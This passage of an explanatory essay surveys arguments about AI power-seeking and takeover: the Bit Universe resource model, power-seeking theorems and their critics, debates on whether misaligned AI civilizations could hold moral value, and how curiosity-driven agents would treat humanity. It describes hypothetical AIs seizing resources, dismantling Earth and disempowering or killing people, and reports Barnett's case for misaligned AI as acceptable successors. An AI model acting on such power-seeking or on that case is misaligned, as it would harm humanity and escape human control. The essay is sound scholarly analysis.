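If the agent leaves its neighbors alone, it has to burn half of its own cells to fix the other half. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions start with at least as many 0s as there are cells in the region the agent is indifferent to, every optimal plan burns all of that region's cells, or all but one.

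Caring a little about the neighbors might not save them. In the example, burning their region gains the AI two points. If it got a one-point bonus for leaving the region untouched, it would burn it anyway, whereas a three-point bonus would be enough to stop it. (How large a bonus the Earth would need depends on what it would cost to spare it.)

It also matters what the AI cares about. If it valued 1s in the neighboring region just as it does in its own, it would burn some of the neighbors' cells or set them to 1, depending on the weights. The neighbors' preference for the pattern 1011 would still give it no reason to keep that pattern.

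Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. However much matter there is elsewhere, an AI would still have reason to take resources from any region where it would gain more than it used. Tipler would need to show that an AI would use more resources taking ours than it would gain. Similarly, they answer people who expect AIs to trade with us that an AI indifferent to us would trade only while trading got it more than force.

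The model is very idealized. The AI always finds the best plan, has no body that its surroundings could damage, and is never worse off for having more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that a real system would have to rely on approximations, and that they can't predict from their model when such a system would start behaving this way.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more basic objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He thinks results like this are mostly about trade-offs and add little to familiar discussions of them. An agent that doesn't care about its neighbors will sacrifice them for something it does care about, but the model assumes this indifference, so it can't show that real AIs would be indifferent. This is a fair criticism of the model as a forecast. The model is still a good answer to Tipler, who hoped that even an indifferent AI would leave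 us alone.

### One end state against three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines which actions would serve most goals, without assuming a particular one. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible.

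Suppose an AI is at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up forever in state A, which we can think of as being switched off. If it goes right, it enters a hall with three doors, which lead to states B, C and D, and it stays forever in whichever state it chooses. Because the end state lasts forever, rewards along the way hardly matter, and the AI should head for the end state with the highest reward.

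If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, ignoring ties, each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward, so the AI goes left with probability 1/4 and right with probability 3/4. Counting cases gives the same proportions without a random draw. Four different rewards can go to four states in 24 ways, and the highest lands on A in 6 of them and behind one of the doors in the other 18. With 999 doors, the probability of going right would be 99.9 per cent.

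Turner and colleagues prove more general versions of this. If one choice leads to a larger set of long-run outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many of the reshuffled goals favor the first choice as the second. Their examples include Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed, where most goals favor not dying immediately because dying leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach.

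Avoiding a dead end is much less alarming than taking over a galaxy. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal agents with long time horizons would also gather resources at others' expense, but call this a conjecture. Their proofs also cover only optimal behavior in finite worlds.

Even in those worlds, the more powerful position isn't always the one that most goals favor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. Power measures how well an agent could do from a position, averaged over randomly drawn goals. But the move to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of those goals. A position's average can be high because an agent would do very well there under a few goals, even if it would do slightly better elsewhere under most.

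### Where the goals come from

The probability of 3/4 isn't a forecast, because nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. To say that "most goals" favor something, we need a way of counting goals. Turner and colleagues give every reshuffling of the rewards equal weight, although they acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, counts the goals that someone could describe compactly. That includes a goal that takes one sentence to state but excludes most of the strange goals that a random draw would produce.

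In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's preferences. His random agent prefers some outcomes to others, could have any pattern of preferences, and is equally likely to have any reshuffling of them. He compares options by the prospects they leave open, where a prospect is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one option leaves open every prospect that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it over the other. If it expands the range of prospects in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

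But real options can rarely be ranked so neatly. Someone who becomes a surgeon gives up some of what a concert pianist can do, and vice versa. Tarsney proves that many options have no such ranking, so knowing that random agents favor power wouldn't tell us which option they would choose. He thinks the predictions are more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI deciding whether to settle an empty galaxy is close to that case, because with the whole galaxy it could do nearly everything it could have done at home and far more.

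Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in "Instrumental Divergence". He accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. As Thorstad reports it, if we assume little about an AI's designers, we can expect the AI only to keep its options open, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then everyone has a reason to want it.

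Tarsney agrees that his proofs are elementary but thinks they still have consequences. If a position expanded an agent's prospects in every direction, the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says he would find more money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Supporting the third claim requires showing that AIs will care so little about anything else that they would accept the catastrophe.

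He also objects that the theorems leave out the people who design AIs. Suppose that designers in the fork example train AIs to accept being switched off, and 90 per cent of the trained AIs give state A the highest reward. Nine in ten would go left, even though 18 of the 24 possible reshufflings still favor going right. Turner and colleagues' theorem would still be true, but it would be a poor guide to what those AIs would do.

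However anyone samples possible goals, an AI still has a reason to take resources if its goal is open-ended, it can gather them easily, and it gives too little weight to whatever is in the way. Training could prevent this by giving the AI a limited goal or by making it care enough about what it would destroy.

Nobody has proved that training will reliably do either, or that it will fail to. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies will be hard. Experiments on language models can provide some evidence, but more theorems about randomly drawn goals probably can't.

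### Gathering and spending

The argument so far concerns the resources an AI gathers, but its terminal goals determine what it ultimately uses them for. Bostrom's list of possible uses for extra matter includes new lives and civilizations, so an AI that wanted as many thriving minds as possible could launch the same probes as a paperclip maximizer.

Instrumental convergence would likely make AIs with very different terminal values behave alike while they were taking over the galaxy. This similarity is not very important, because the takeover could be short compared with the time in which an AI could use the galaxy's resources. Crossing the Milky Way at half the speed of light takes about 200,000 years, which is only 0.002 per cent of the about 10 billion years that a star like the Sun shines.

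Pursuing instrumental goals could also use up most of the matter an AI controls. An AI with an open-ended goal has a reason to limit its tools, since material in a probe or a defensive wall isn't yet a paperclip or a happy mind. It might still need a great many tools, for example if research kept improving production. If the goal is modest, tools could take up nearly everything. Bostrom's 32 paperclips would weigh about as much as a slice of bread, but if the AI never stopped checking them, the rest of its galaxy could consist of inspection machinery and its defenses.

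A better goal could lead to a galaxy that looked much the same. An AI that cared only about keeping one planet full of happy people might turn every other star system into computers and defenses. In both cases, most of the galaxy's value would depend on whether the machinery had experiences, and the AI wouldn't have chosen the machinery for its experiences. Competition between expanding civilizations could also push them to spend their resources on tools, even if their goals were open-ended.

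The loss of existing life is the most worrying way convergence could dominate. An AI threatens whatever it finds in its path if it gives those things too little weight, even when many people would admire its aims. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might take the Earth apart because the same matter could support far more happy minds than there are people alive today. In the Bit Universe, the neighbors lose their pattern whether the AI burns their cells or changes them all to 1s.

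Instrumental convergence doesn't settle what would replace existing life, because it also applies to an AI that takes the galaxy's resources to fill it with good lives. To predict a galaxy of worthless objects, we would need further reason to think that the AI's terminal goals don't include anyone's welfare, and that its tools and workers would add little value of their own.

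## The case that an AI with strange goals could still fill space with worthwhile lives

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that we shouldn't assume a misaligned AI would leave the galaxy without much value. He judged futures by total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future is the one with the most total welfare, whether humans or machines enjoy it. By that standard, he concluded, a galaxy run by misaligned AIs might be about as good as one run by humans, or even better.

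He was partly replying to Bostrom's calculation of how many lives we lose by failing to settle space. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the stars near us unused, but an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization, so we can't calculate the loss by assuming that nobody will live around those stars.

### Happy paperclip makers

Barnett's argument has three steps. The first is that an AI civilization could be conscious whatever it pursued. He imagines a society of paperclip maximizers who feel real satisfaction whenever they make another paperclip, and he sees nothing contradictory in the idea. He also suspects that consciousness arises naturally in complex minds, so it might be hard to build an advanced civilization without it. (Whether machines can feel anything is a large question in its own right.)

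The second step is that satisfying an odd desire can be good for whoever has it. Some people long for a luxury wristwatch. Barnett doesn't think this desire is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but getting the watch can still make its owner happy. The value is in the owner's life, so to judge a galaxy full of paperclips, we also have to consider the lives of the AIs that wanted them.

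This step is more persuasive if there are many AIs. A trillion paperclip makers could have a trillion satisfying lives, but a single system that ran the whole galaxy might count as only one, however large it was. One commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that most people who expect a disaster picture one powerful process that achieves its goal, with little room for joy or friendship, rather than anything they would call a civilization.

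The third step is a comparison with humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from wanting children, most people show little interest in adding conscious beings to the universe. Barnett thinks that when we do create them, we usually want to use them for something else, as when we breed animals for meat. If we controlled a galaxy, we might do no better than the AIs at filling it with worthwhile lives.

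In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett describes misaligned AIs as having moral value comparable to humans, and says he would be happy to bring them into the legal system. He reasons that they will probably be conscious and, having learned from human data, will probably share many of our moral concepts. The AIs he has in mind are less strange than a paperclip maximizer. He compares them to employees, who don't want exactly what their employer wants but still fit into the culture around them.

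He thinks that if we care about people alive today, it's clearly valuable to build AIs that share human preferences, since most people strongly prefer not to die. He makes only a cautious claim about the far future, putting the chance that alignment work makes things worse by total utilitarian standards at more than 30 per cent, and perhaps more than 40.

### What people would do with a galaxy

Barnett expects humans with obedient AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Those AIs would be conscious only if conscious workers were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted. A civilization of misaligned AIs would face similar costs, so he sees little reason to expect the number of conscious workers to differ between the two civilizations.

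Some human values might even limit the total amount of welfare. Many people want to leave wild places alone, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centers full of happy minds. People in rich countries also tend to have small families and high incomes, but a much larger population of AIs, each consuming less, could have more welfare in total.

His low expectations of us have some support. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes eutopia as fragile. This is the opposite of what the research organization Forethought calls "easy eutopia", the view that society would reach a near-best future in many different ways, without aiming at anything very specific. If MacAskill is right, a human-run galaxy could be pleasant and still fall far short of what was possible.

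But an AI is also unlikely to hit a small target by accident. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* describes two ways a society might still hit one. Most people might come to accept the right moral view and act on it, or a few people might hold that view and strike a good enough compromise with everyone else. Barnett's description of what people want now seems broadly accurate, but it doesn't rule out either, particularly over millions of years.

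### An automated PepsiCo

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had considered the same question in "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018). Many people, he wrote, think we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He suspected they were picturing AIs as children who would spread through the universe making some strange new kind of art. He thought it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing some strange new kind of profit.

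Christiano admits that neither comparison is accurate. The useful part of his essay is the distinction between an AI being a moral patient and an AI having good preferences, meaning that we would be glad to see it shape the future. He thinks the two may be related in complicated ways, but that the second matters most for the long-run future.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a LessWrong post about the essay, compares AIs with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer or have rich mental lives. A being can deserve moral consideration, as a pig might, even if we wouldn't want it to decide what happens to a galaxy.

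Christiano worries that compassionate people will run the two together. They might start by arguing, correctly, that we should care about an AI's welfare, and end up arguing that we should let it do as it likes. Companies could make this worse by designing AIs to attract sympathy. He imagines a PepsiCo-like AI that is better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. (He also recognizes the opposite risk, which is that we'll be cruel to AIs that do deserve sympathy.)

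Barnett could accept all of this and still reply that a galaxy with a bad ruler might have trillions of happy inhabitants. Christiano answered in a comment under the essay that even if the objects an AI wanted to make turned out to be conscious and have valuable experiences, the amount of value would probably still be too small to matter, "because no one is optimizing for it".

Christiano expects an AI pursuing other goals to create far less value as a by-product than the same resources could produce if they were used to create value deliberately. Similarly, heat from a steelworks might warm a few nearby houses, but someone whose aim was to warm houses would build something very different and warm far more of them with the same coal. Christiano's view is a judgment about how much better deliberate design does than luck, and he doesn't try to prove it.

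### Successors we might welcome

Christiano doesn't think every misaligned AI would be worthless. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth at least nine tenths as much as an aligned AI.

To show that a misaligned AI could pass this test, he describes a deliberately outlandish way to make one. We simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilization slightly less mature than ours. Then we test whether its people are nice, meaning they would hand their own world to a nice simulated civilization rather than run a serious risk of extinction. If they pass, we tell them about the real world and give them control of it.

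If every nice civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and less generous civilizations would get nothing. The new owners might want things we had never thought of, but Christiano suspects that much of what is good about us doesn't depend on the fine details of our history. He admits that the plan is impractical and calls it "completely insane", but it shows that an AI isn't automatically a bad successor just because nobody designed its goals.

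Forced to guess, he estimated that this approach could recover 25 per cent of the expected value we would lose by building misaligned AI, but said that with more thought the figure could fall to zero or rise above 90 per cent. This fits with his low opinion of by-products, because he expects the value to come from AIs whose aims are worth achieving. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, since we could think for longer and hand over control later if that seemed right. If we hand it over now, we can't count on getting it back.

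Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, makes a bolder but still conditional case for what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He emphasizes that it should be conscious and autopoietic. In biology, "autopoietic" describes things that create and maintain themselves. Faggella uses it for a mind that keeps expanding into new abilities and new forms of value.

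An automated PepsiCo with no inner life would fail his first criterion, and a galaxy of identical contented minds would presumably fail the second. But meeting both criteria wouldn't ensure that a successor treated others well. A conscious, endlessly creative AI could still make its workers miserable. In Christiano's terms, consciousness helps make the AI a moral patient, but we'd still need to know whether its preferences were good.

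Forethought discusses handing control to AIs that pursue the good, and the worry that the result would seem alien to us. One suggestion is a deal in which present-day values govern the space around us, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Since almost all of the reachable universe is distant, a total utilitarian could get nearly everything they wanted without displacing anyone on Earth.

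### Who would be trying?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Barnett's post with an argument close to Christiano's. He expects the vast majority of the future's moral value to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it, and only a tiny fraction from minds that happen to be conscious while they do economic work. He thinks lives run on computers and designed to be as good as possible would contain far more value per unit of computation than the working life of an AI that makes chips.

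Greenblatt therefore thinks it matters less that most people aren't utilitarians. Suppose 10 per cent of a galaxy's wealth belongs to people who have thought hard about ethics and want to do as much good as they can, and the rest to people who care about status. The second group might spend its money on fancier land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The first group could then buy computing power cheaply and end up with much more than a tenth of it.

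Barnett objected that this gives too much weight to altruism. If an AI gives itself an intensely happy experience for selfish reasons, a utilitarian should value that as much as the same experience given to somebody else. He at first accepted Greenblatt's summary that most of the value would come from workers' minds, but then withdrew his agreement. He explained that his main point was that he didn't see much difference between AIs consuming things and humans doing so.

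Greenblatt replied that a selfish being has no particular reason to create more beings. Because there are only about 10 billion humans, he thinks they would be a hugely inefficient way of producing welfare, and the same would apply to a few selfish AIs. He also doubts that AIs built with current methods would care about their own experiences at all, since he expects them to want certain outcomes in the world.

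This is a good reply to the claim that selfish consumption would fill a galaxy with value, but it applies to humans as well. Barnett's case is strongest if humans stay few and selfish while AIs multiply, and Greenblatt's is strongest if even a small share of humans become serious about doing good. Greenblatt guesses that, by his own standards, the future would be worth 5 to 20 times less if left to other humans and 20 to 100 times less if left to misaligned AIs. Those ranges meet at 20, so his disagreement with Barnett is smaller than it sounds. He also says that his points don't make a clear case against misaligned AI, and that the existing written arguments for human control are fairly weak.

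Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered a simple model with a million possible value systems, one of which is utilitarianism. Humans hold a random thousand of them, which we know include utilitarianism. An aligned AI that weighted these thousand equally would give utilitarianism a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned AI also holds a random selection, but we don't know which value systems are in it. If it holds a thousand, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that utilitarianism is among them, where it would again get a weight of 1 in 1,000. Its expected weight is therefore 1 in a million.

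Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us fear our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago and might not last another 500. Shah accepted that changing values could be bad, but he expects future humans to have much more in common with him than an AI would. He thinks some people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, all of which an AI might lack.

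Barnett thinks AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain, and might lack some of the intuitions that lead humans away from utilitarianism. Shah pointed out that they might just as easily lack the intuitions that lead humans toward it. This seems right, since an AI with no attachment to wilderness wouldn't replace a forest with happy minds unless it also wanted happy minds. But Shah's model assumes that the AI's values are drawn independently of human values, so it can't be used to estimate how much an AI would pick up from the people who trained it.

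### Humans, aliens and squiggles

Nate Soares ranked several possible futures in a 2022 essay. He put humans with an aligned superintelligence at the top, followed by humans who never build one, then a typical alien species acting on its considered wishes, and finally a typical misaligned AI. He suspects that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step.

Soares wants us to build sentient minds in silicon with new kinds of joy, and to meet aliens who change our ideas of what is good, so he isn't attached to human bodies or present-day tastes. He prefers aliens to misaligned AIs because aliens would have evolved, perhaps under some of the same pressures that made our ancestors care about one another. Training is a different process, which he expects to produce systems that are good at tasks, so there is less reason to expect anything like kindness from them.

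Soares also disagrees with Barnett about consciousness. He is about 90 per cent confident that, if we built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 in 100 would be conscious. He describes his numbers as rough and unstable, and admits that he could easily be wrong to rank aliens above paperclip maximizers. He gives reasons for his ranking, but the ranking itself isn't independent evidence that he's right.

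The essay does help answer Barnett's complaint that preferring a human future is a form of species prejudice. Soares imagines a civilization of ant-people about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species that hasn't yet developed advanced technology. We would want to protect the Fuzzies even if neither species cared about us. Some humans care about every kind of mind, a concern the ant-people may not share. Someone who cares equally about all species therefore still has a reason to care which species is in charge.

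### Putting numbers on it

Some invented figures show how much a galaxy's value depends on whether anybody is trying to create good lives. Let 1 be the value of a galaxy if all its energy went to the best possible lives. Suppose a misaligned AI uses 1 per cent of the galaxy's energy to run conscious workers, whose lives contain a thousandth as much value per joule as the best lives. The galaxy's value is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. If somebody used a tenth of the energy for the best possible lives, the value would be 0.1, which is 10,000 times as much.

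| How the galaxy uses its energy | Share that runs these minds | Value per joule, compared with the best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers as a by-product | 1% | 1/1,000 | 0.00001 |
| Many more conscious minds | 50% | 1/1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Many more minds, with much better lives | 50% | 1/10 | 0.05 |
| Good lives created on purpose | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lives created on purpose by someone with a different idea of the good | 10% | 1/100 | 0.001 |

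Barnett would dispute the first row. If the AIs work and also enjoy what they consume, far more than 1 per cent of the energy might go to conscious minds. He also expects that engineers could fit more moral value into a given amount of matter with AIs than with humans. Changing both figures, as in the third row, raises the total 5,000-fold, to half of what the deliberate project achieves.

He would also dispute the fourth row's description of humans. Suppose people used only a millionth of their galaxy's energy to create good lives. That would add 0.000001, a tenth of what the workers in the first row contribute. Humans would presumably have AI workers too, so their galaxy would yield about 0.000011, compared with 0.00001 for the AI's. The two would be almost equally good, which is roughly Barnett's view.

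The last row comes from Greenblatt's suggestion that two civilizations could both try to create good experiences and still disagree about which are best. He thinks one could easily get only a hundredth as much value from its computers as the other would, judged by the other's standards. So even an AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with wonderful lives might disappoint us, although in this example the result would still be 100 times better than the case in the first row.

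All of these results assume that the minds' lives are good. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the risk of vast future suffering, warned in a comment on Christiano's essay that pain may be an efficient way to control workers' behavior. The commenter who discussed powerful processes made a similar point about fear and stress. If the workers in the first row suffered as much as the table assumes they benefit, the result would be −0.00001. That is far smaller than 0.1 in size, but people who give extra weight to suffering might care about it more than anything else in the table, since 1 per cent of a galaxy is about a billion star systems.

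The workers probably account for little of the good that a misaligned AI might do. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI would spend a tenth of its galaxy on the best possible lives is worth 0.00001 on average, as much as all the workers in the first row. Unless by-product lives are far more numerous or far better than assumed in that row, Barnett's case depends mainly on whether a misaligned AI might want other minds to flourish, and whether humans would want this more than the AI would.

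## What an AI that valued understanding above all would do

Musk expects that an AI that wants knowledge for its own sake would keep humanity because we are interesting, but whether it would depends on what it counts as knowledge. Two of the definitions computer scientists have proposed are precise enough to work out how an AI following either one would treat random noise, a solved problem and a planet full of people.

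### Two definitions of curiosity

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its whole world. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to worlds that involve chance.

Their agent has a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a weight, w, which is how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of these weights, measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses make one bit of uncertainty, and four make two bits. The reward for an observation is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty:

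reward = Ent(w before) − Ent(w after)

If an experiment rules out two of four equally likely theories, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the agent earns 1.

The other definition is Schmidhuber's. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has ever observed and looks for patterns that let it store the same record in less space. Newton's law of gravity is a pattern of this kind, since a short formula can replace much of a long list of measurements of falling apples. The agent's reward is the space it saves by learning:

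reward = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

Here h is the record so far, and C is the number of bits that the old or new compression program needs to reproduce it. If the old program needs a million bits and the new one needs 900,000, the agent's reward is 100,000.

Both definitions are theoretical. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes agents like Orseau's as models of rational behavior rather than practical programs. The models are still useful here because they show what curiosity would lead to in an agent with no other motive.

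### The noisy television

A simpler definition rewards surprise. Schmidhuber used it in a 1990 design, optimistically assuming that a bad prediction is always a chance to learn. But he soon pointed out that random events produce bad predictions forever. An agent of this kind might keep watching static on a television.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the example in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, using a virtual maze of nine rooms with a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents also rewarded for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents a button that changed the channel at random. The agents rewarded for prediction errors now learned far more slowly, although in long runs some still learned to reach the goal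 consistently.

Curiosity worked surprisingly well when there was no television to distract the agents. Burda and colleagues ran agents whose only reward was their own prediction error in 48 Atari games, and one version outscored random play in 75 per cent of them. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict. The researchers suspect that curiosity worked partly because game designers arrange levels to lead curious players onward. An AI exploring the galaxy would not have that help.

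Some of the agents in the maze already defended against noise by predicting only the features of a scene that were connected with their own actions. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out, a television with a remote control defeats this defense, because the agent's own action sets off the noise. Another approach rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in, but counting its visits to each situation isn't feasible when there are too many of them.

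Orseau's and Schmidhuber's definitions both avoid the problem. A knowledge-seeking agent earns nothing from tossing a coin it knows is fair, because all its hypotheses give heads a probability of one half and no toss changes their weights. If it thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or two-headed, it would earn about 0.31 bits on average from the first toss, but never more than 1 bit in total, however many times it tossed the coin. An agent rewarded for surprise would earn 1 bit from every toss of a fair coin, forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also contrasts agents that seek surprise, which noise distracts, with agents that try to work out which world they are in.

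Schmidhuber's agent also ignores the coin, because studying a list of random tosses doesn't help it find a shorter way to record them. It ignores a dark room too, because its record of what it observes there is already as short as it can be.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Aslanides and colleagues put a knowledge-seeking agent in a small grid-shaped maze with a dispenser that gave rewards at random. In one version, the agent knew the maze's layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn, so every move was equally good and it wandered at random. Agents that sought surprise stayed at the dispenser to watch the random rewards.

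In another version, the agent also had to learn the layout. It passed the dispenser early on, ignored it and kept exploring, and by step 440 it had seen more than 90 per cent of the maze. Its goal was the same in both versions, but it explored more in this one because its hypotheses also covered the layout.

This matters for anyone who hopes an AI would find us interesting. *AIXIjs* (2017) counts it as an advantage of these agents that knowledge becomes an objective quantity once somebody has chosen the hypotheses and their starting weights. But if the hypotheses were all about particles, the AI would gain nothing by finding out why people tell jokes. Orseau and his colleagues are most interested in the case where the hypotheses include every world a computer could simulate. Those hypotheses would presumably cover jokes too, but no real machine could consider them all.

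| What earns the reward | Random noise | A solved problem | A living civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Watches forever | Loses interest | Watches while people are hard to predict, but may prefer static |
| Information gain | Ignores it once sure that it is random | Has no preference about what to do | Studies it until only chance is left |
| Compression progress | Ignores it | Loses interest | Studies it while new patterns are cheap enough to find |

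An AI with no preference about what to do next would be unsafe to live near, because it would be as willing to dismantle a city as to leave it standing.

### From interesting to preserved

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a maximally curious AI wouldn't be safe for us even if xAI managed to build one. He compares our position to that of fruit flies. Many scientists are curious about them, but the flies they study usually come to harm.

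Some of Alexander's objections are about how the AI would treat the people it kept. It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Others are about how long its interest would last. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very contented rats, he notes, but once they saw what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. The AI might also not need a whole society. It could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and from then on run simulations that take few resources.

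He also worries about how the AI would interpret curiosity. Random noise is more complex than a human being by some measures, so the AI might replace us with noise. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it could make the job easier by emptying the solar system.

The better definitions deal with the last two worries. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from noise. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An AI that emptied the solar system would learn where everything was, but not what would have happened if it had left the solar system alone.

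Alexander suspects, though, that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something we would find very boring satisfies the definition far better than anything we care about. Schmidhuber's definition seems to have this weakness. A machine could secretly pick a 100-digit key, use it to print a billion digits that look random, and then reveal the key. Once the AI saw the key, it could replace the billion digits in its records with the key and a short program, saving nearly a billion digits of storage. It could then collect the same reward from the next machine. An AI that followed the formula strictly might fill the galaxy with these machines, which would be little better than paperclips.

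The objections about control groups, boredom and dissection would apply even to an AI that wanted to understand people in much the way a good biologist does, so they don't depend on a badly chosen definition. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the only one.

### People as a way of finding things out

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence devoted to truth would kill us, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to find things out.

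Their one-sentence argument covers two jobs that people might do for a curious AI. One is research. But a human scientist takes more than twenty years to train, sleeps a third of the time and can't be in two laboratories at once. An AI that could design researchers from scratch would be very unlikely to choose us.

The AI might instead study us. We have an advantage as subjects, because it could learn more about human beings from us than from anything else. But the people in the argument are happy, healthy and free, and each of those conditions makes them less useful to study. For example, free people drop out of experiments, and healthy people reveal little about disease.

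The argument works even if humans are useful to the AI, as long as it could learn more by using the same resources in some other way. It is therefore a strong argument against expecting a galaxy full of free and happy people. It is weaker as an argument that nobody would survive, because one inhabited planet might take up so few of the AI's resources that even a modest interest in us would be reason enough to keep it.

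### Surprises that no record contains

Musk's remark that a curious mind would want to know what becomes of us suggests a better reply than he gave. Even a perfect record of Europe in 1750, including every brain cell, would not contain Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. There may be no faster way to find out what a civilization will do than to let it continue. An AI that killed us and kept the scans would know everything about people up to that point, but very little about what they would have become.

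Destroying a civilization is also irreversible, and the AI can't know what questions it will want to ask in a million years. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. Wiping out humanity wouldn't be a trap in their sense, because the AI could still study the rest of the universe. But it would permanently rule out some experiments, which gives a careful investigator with plenty of resources a reason not to do it.

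The difficulty with this reply is that something can surprise the AI without teaching it anything. If the AI already understood how composers work, it might be unable to predict the notes of the next symphony and still learn nothing from them, just as it would learn nothing from another toss of a coin it knew was fair. The reply succeeds only if people keep producing things that change the AI's theories or reveal new patterns.

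A made-up example shows what this requires. Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty about how human societies work, and each year of study removes half of what remains. In one case, the societies never develop anything fundamentally new. In the other, new developments, such as an unfamiliar form of government or a new kind of art, add 2 bits of uncertainty each year.

| Year of study | Bits learned if nothing new develops | Bits learned if the society keeps developing |
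|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 31 | 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 2 |

If the AI could learn 1.5 bits a year by turning the Earth into a particle accelerator, it would lose interest in the first society within ten years but would keep the second for as long as that society continued to develop. If the accelerator yielded 5 bits a year, the AI would dismantle both within a decade. So the reply might save us, but only if we always provide at least as much real novelty as the AI could get by using the same matter another way. Schmidhuber builds this comparison into his agent, which gets bored with anything that takes more effort to understand than the alternatives.

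Human culture has been producing novelty for thousands of years and shows no sign of stopping, but what is novel to us may not be novel to a superintelligence. The digits of pi look random to someone guessing them one at a time, but someone who knows the right short program can produce them all. We have no good way to tell whether a superintelligence would see only a dozen basic themes in human history, where we see endless variety, or would see depths that we miss.

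### Simulations, samples and unhappy subjects

Even if civilizations never became boring, the AI might not need the original one. Simulations that take little computing power would answer some questions. Alexander mentions the computer game *SimCity*, whose citizens are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. The AI could study traffic with a simulation like that without creating any moral patients. But to find out what religions people will invent next, it would have to simulate human thought in such detail that the simulated people might themselves be moral patients.

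So a curious AI could end up creating a great many simulated minds. It would also have a reason to switch off each simulation once it had its answer.

Samples would be enough for other questions. Ten thousand people picked at random are enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. Studying the other eight billion would add little, so the AI would have little reason to preserve most of them. But if the AI were studying civilizations instead of individuals, Earth would be a sample of one, and the AI would want more civilizations to study.

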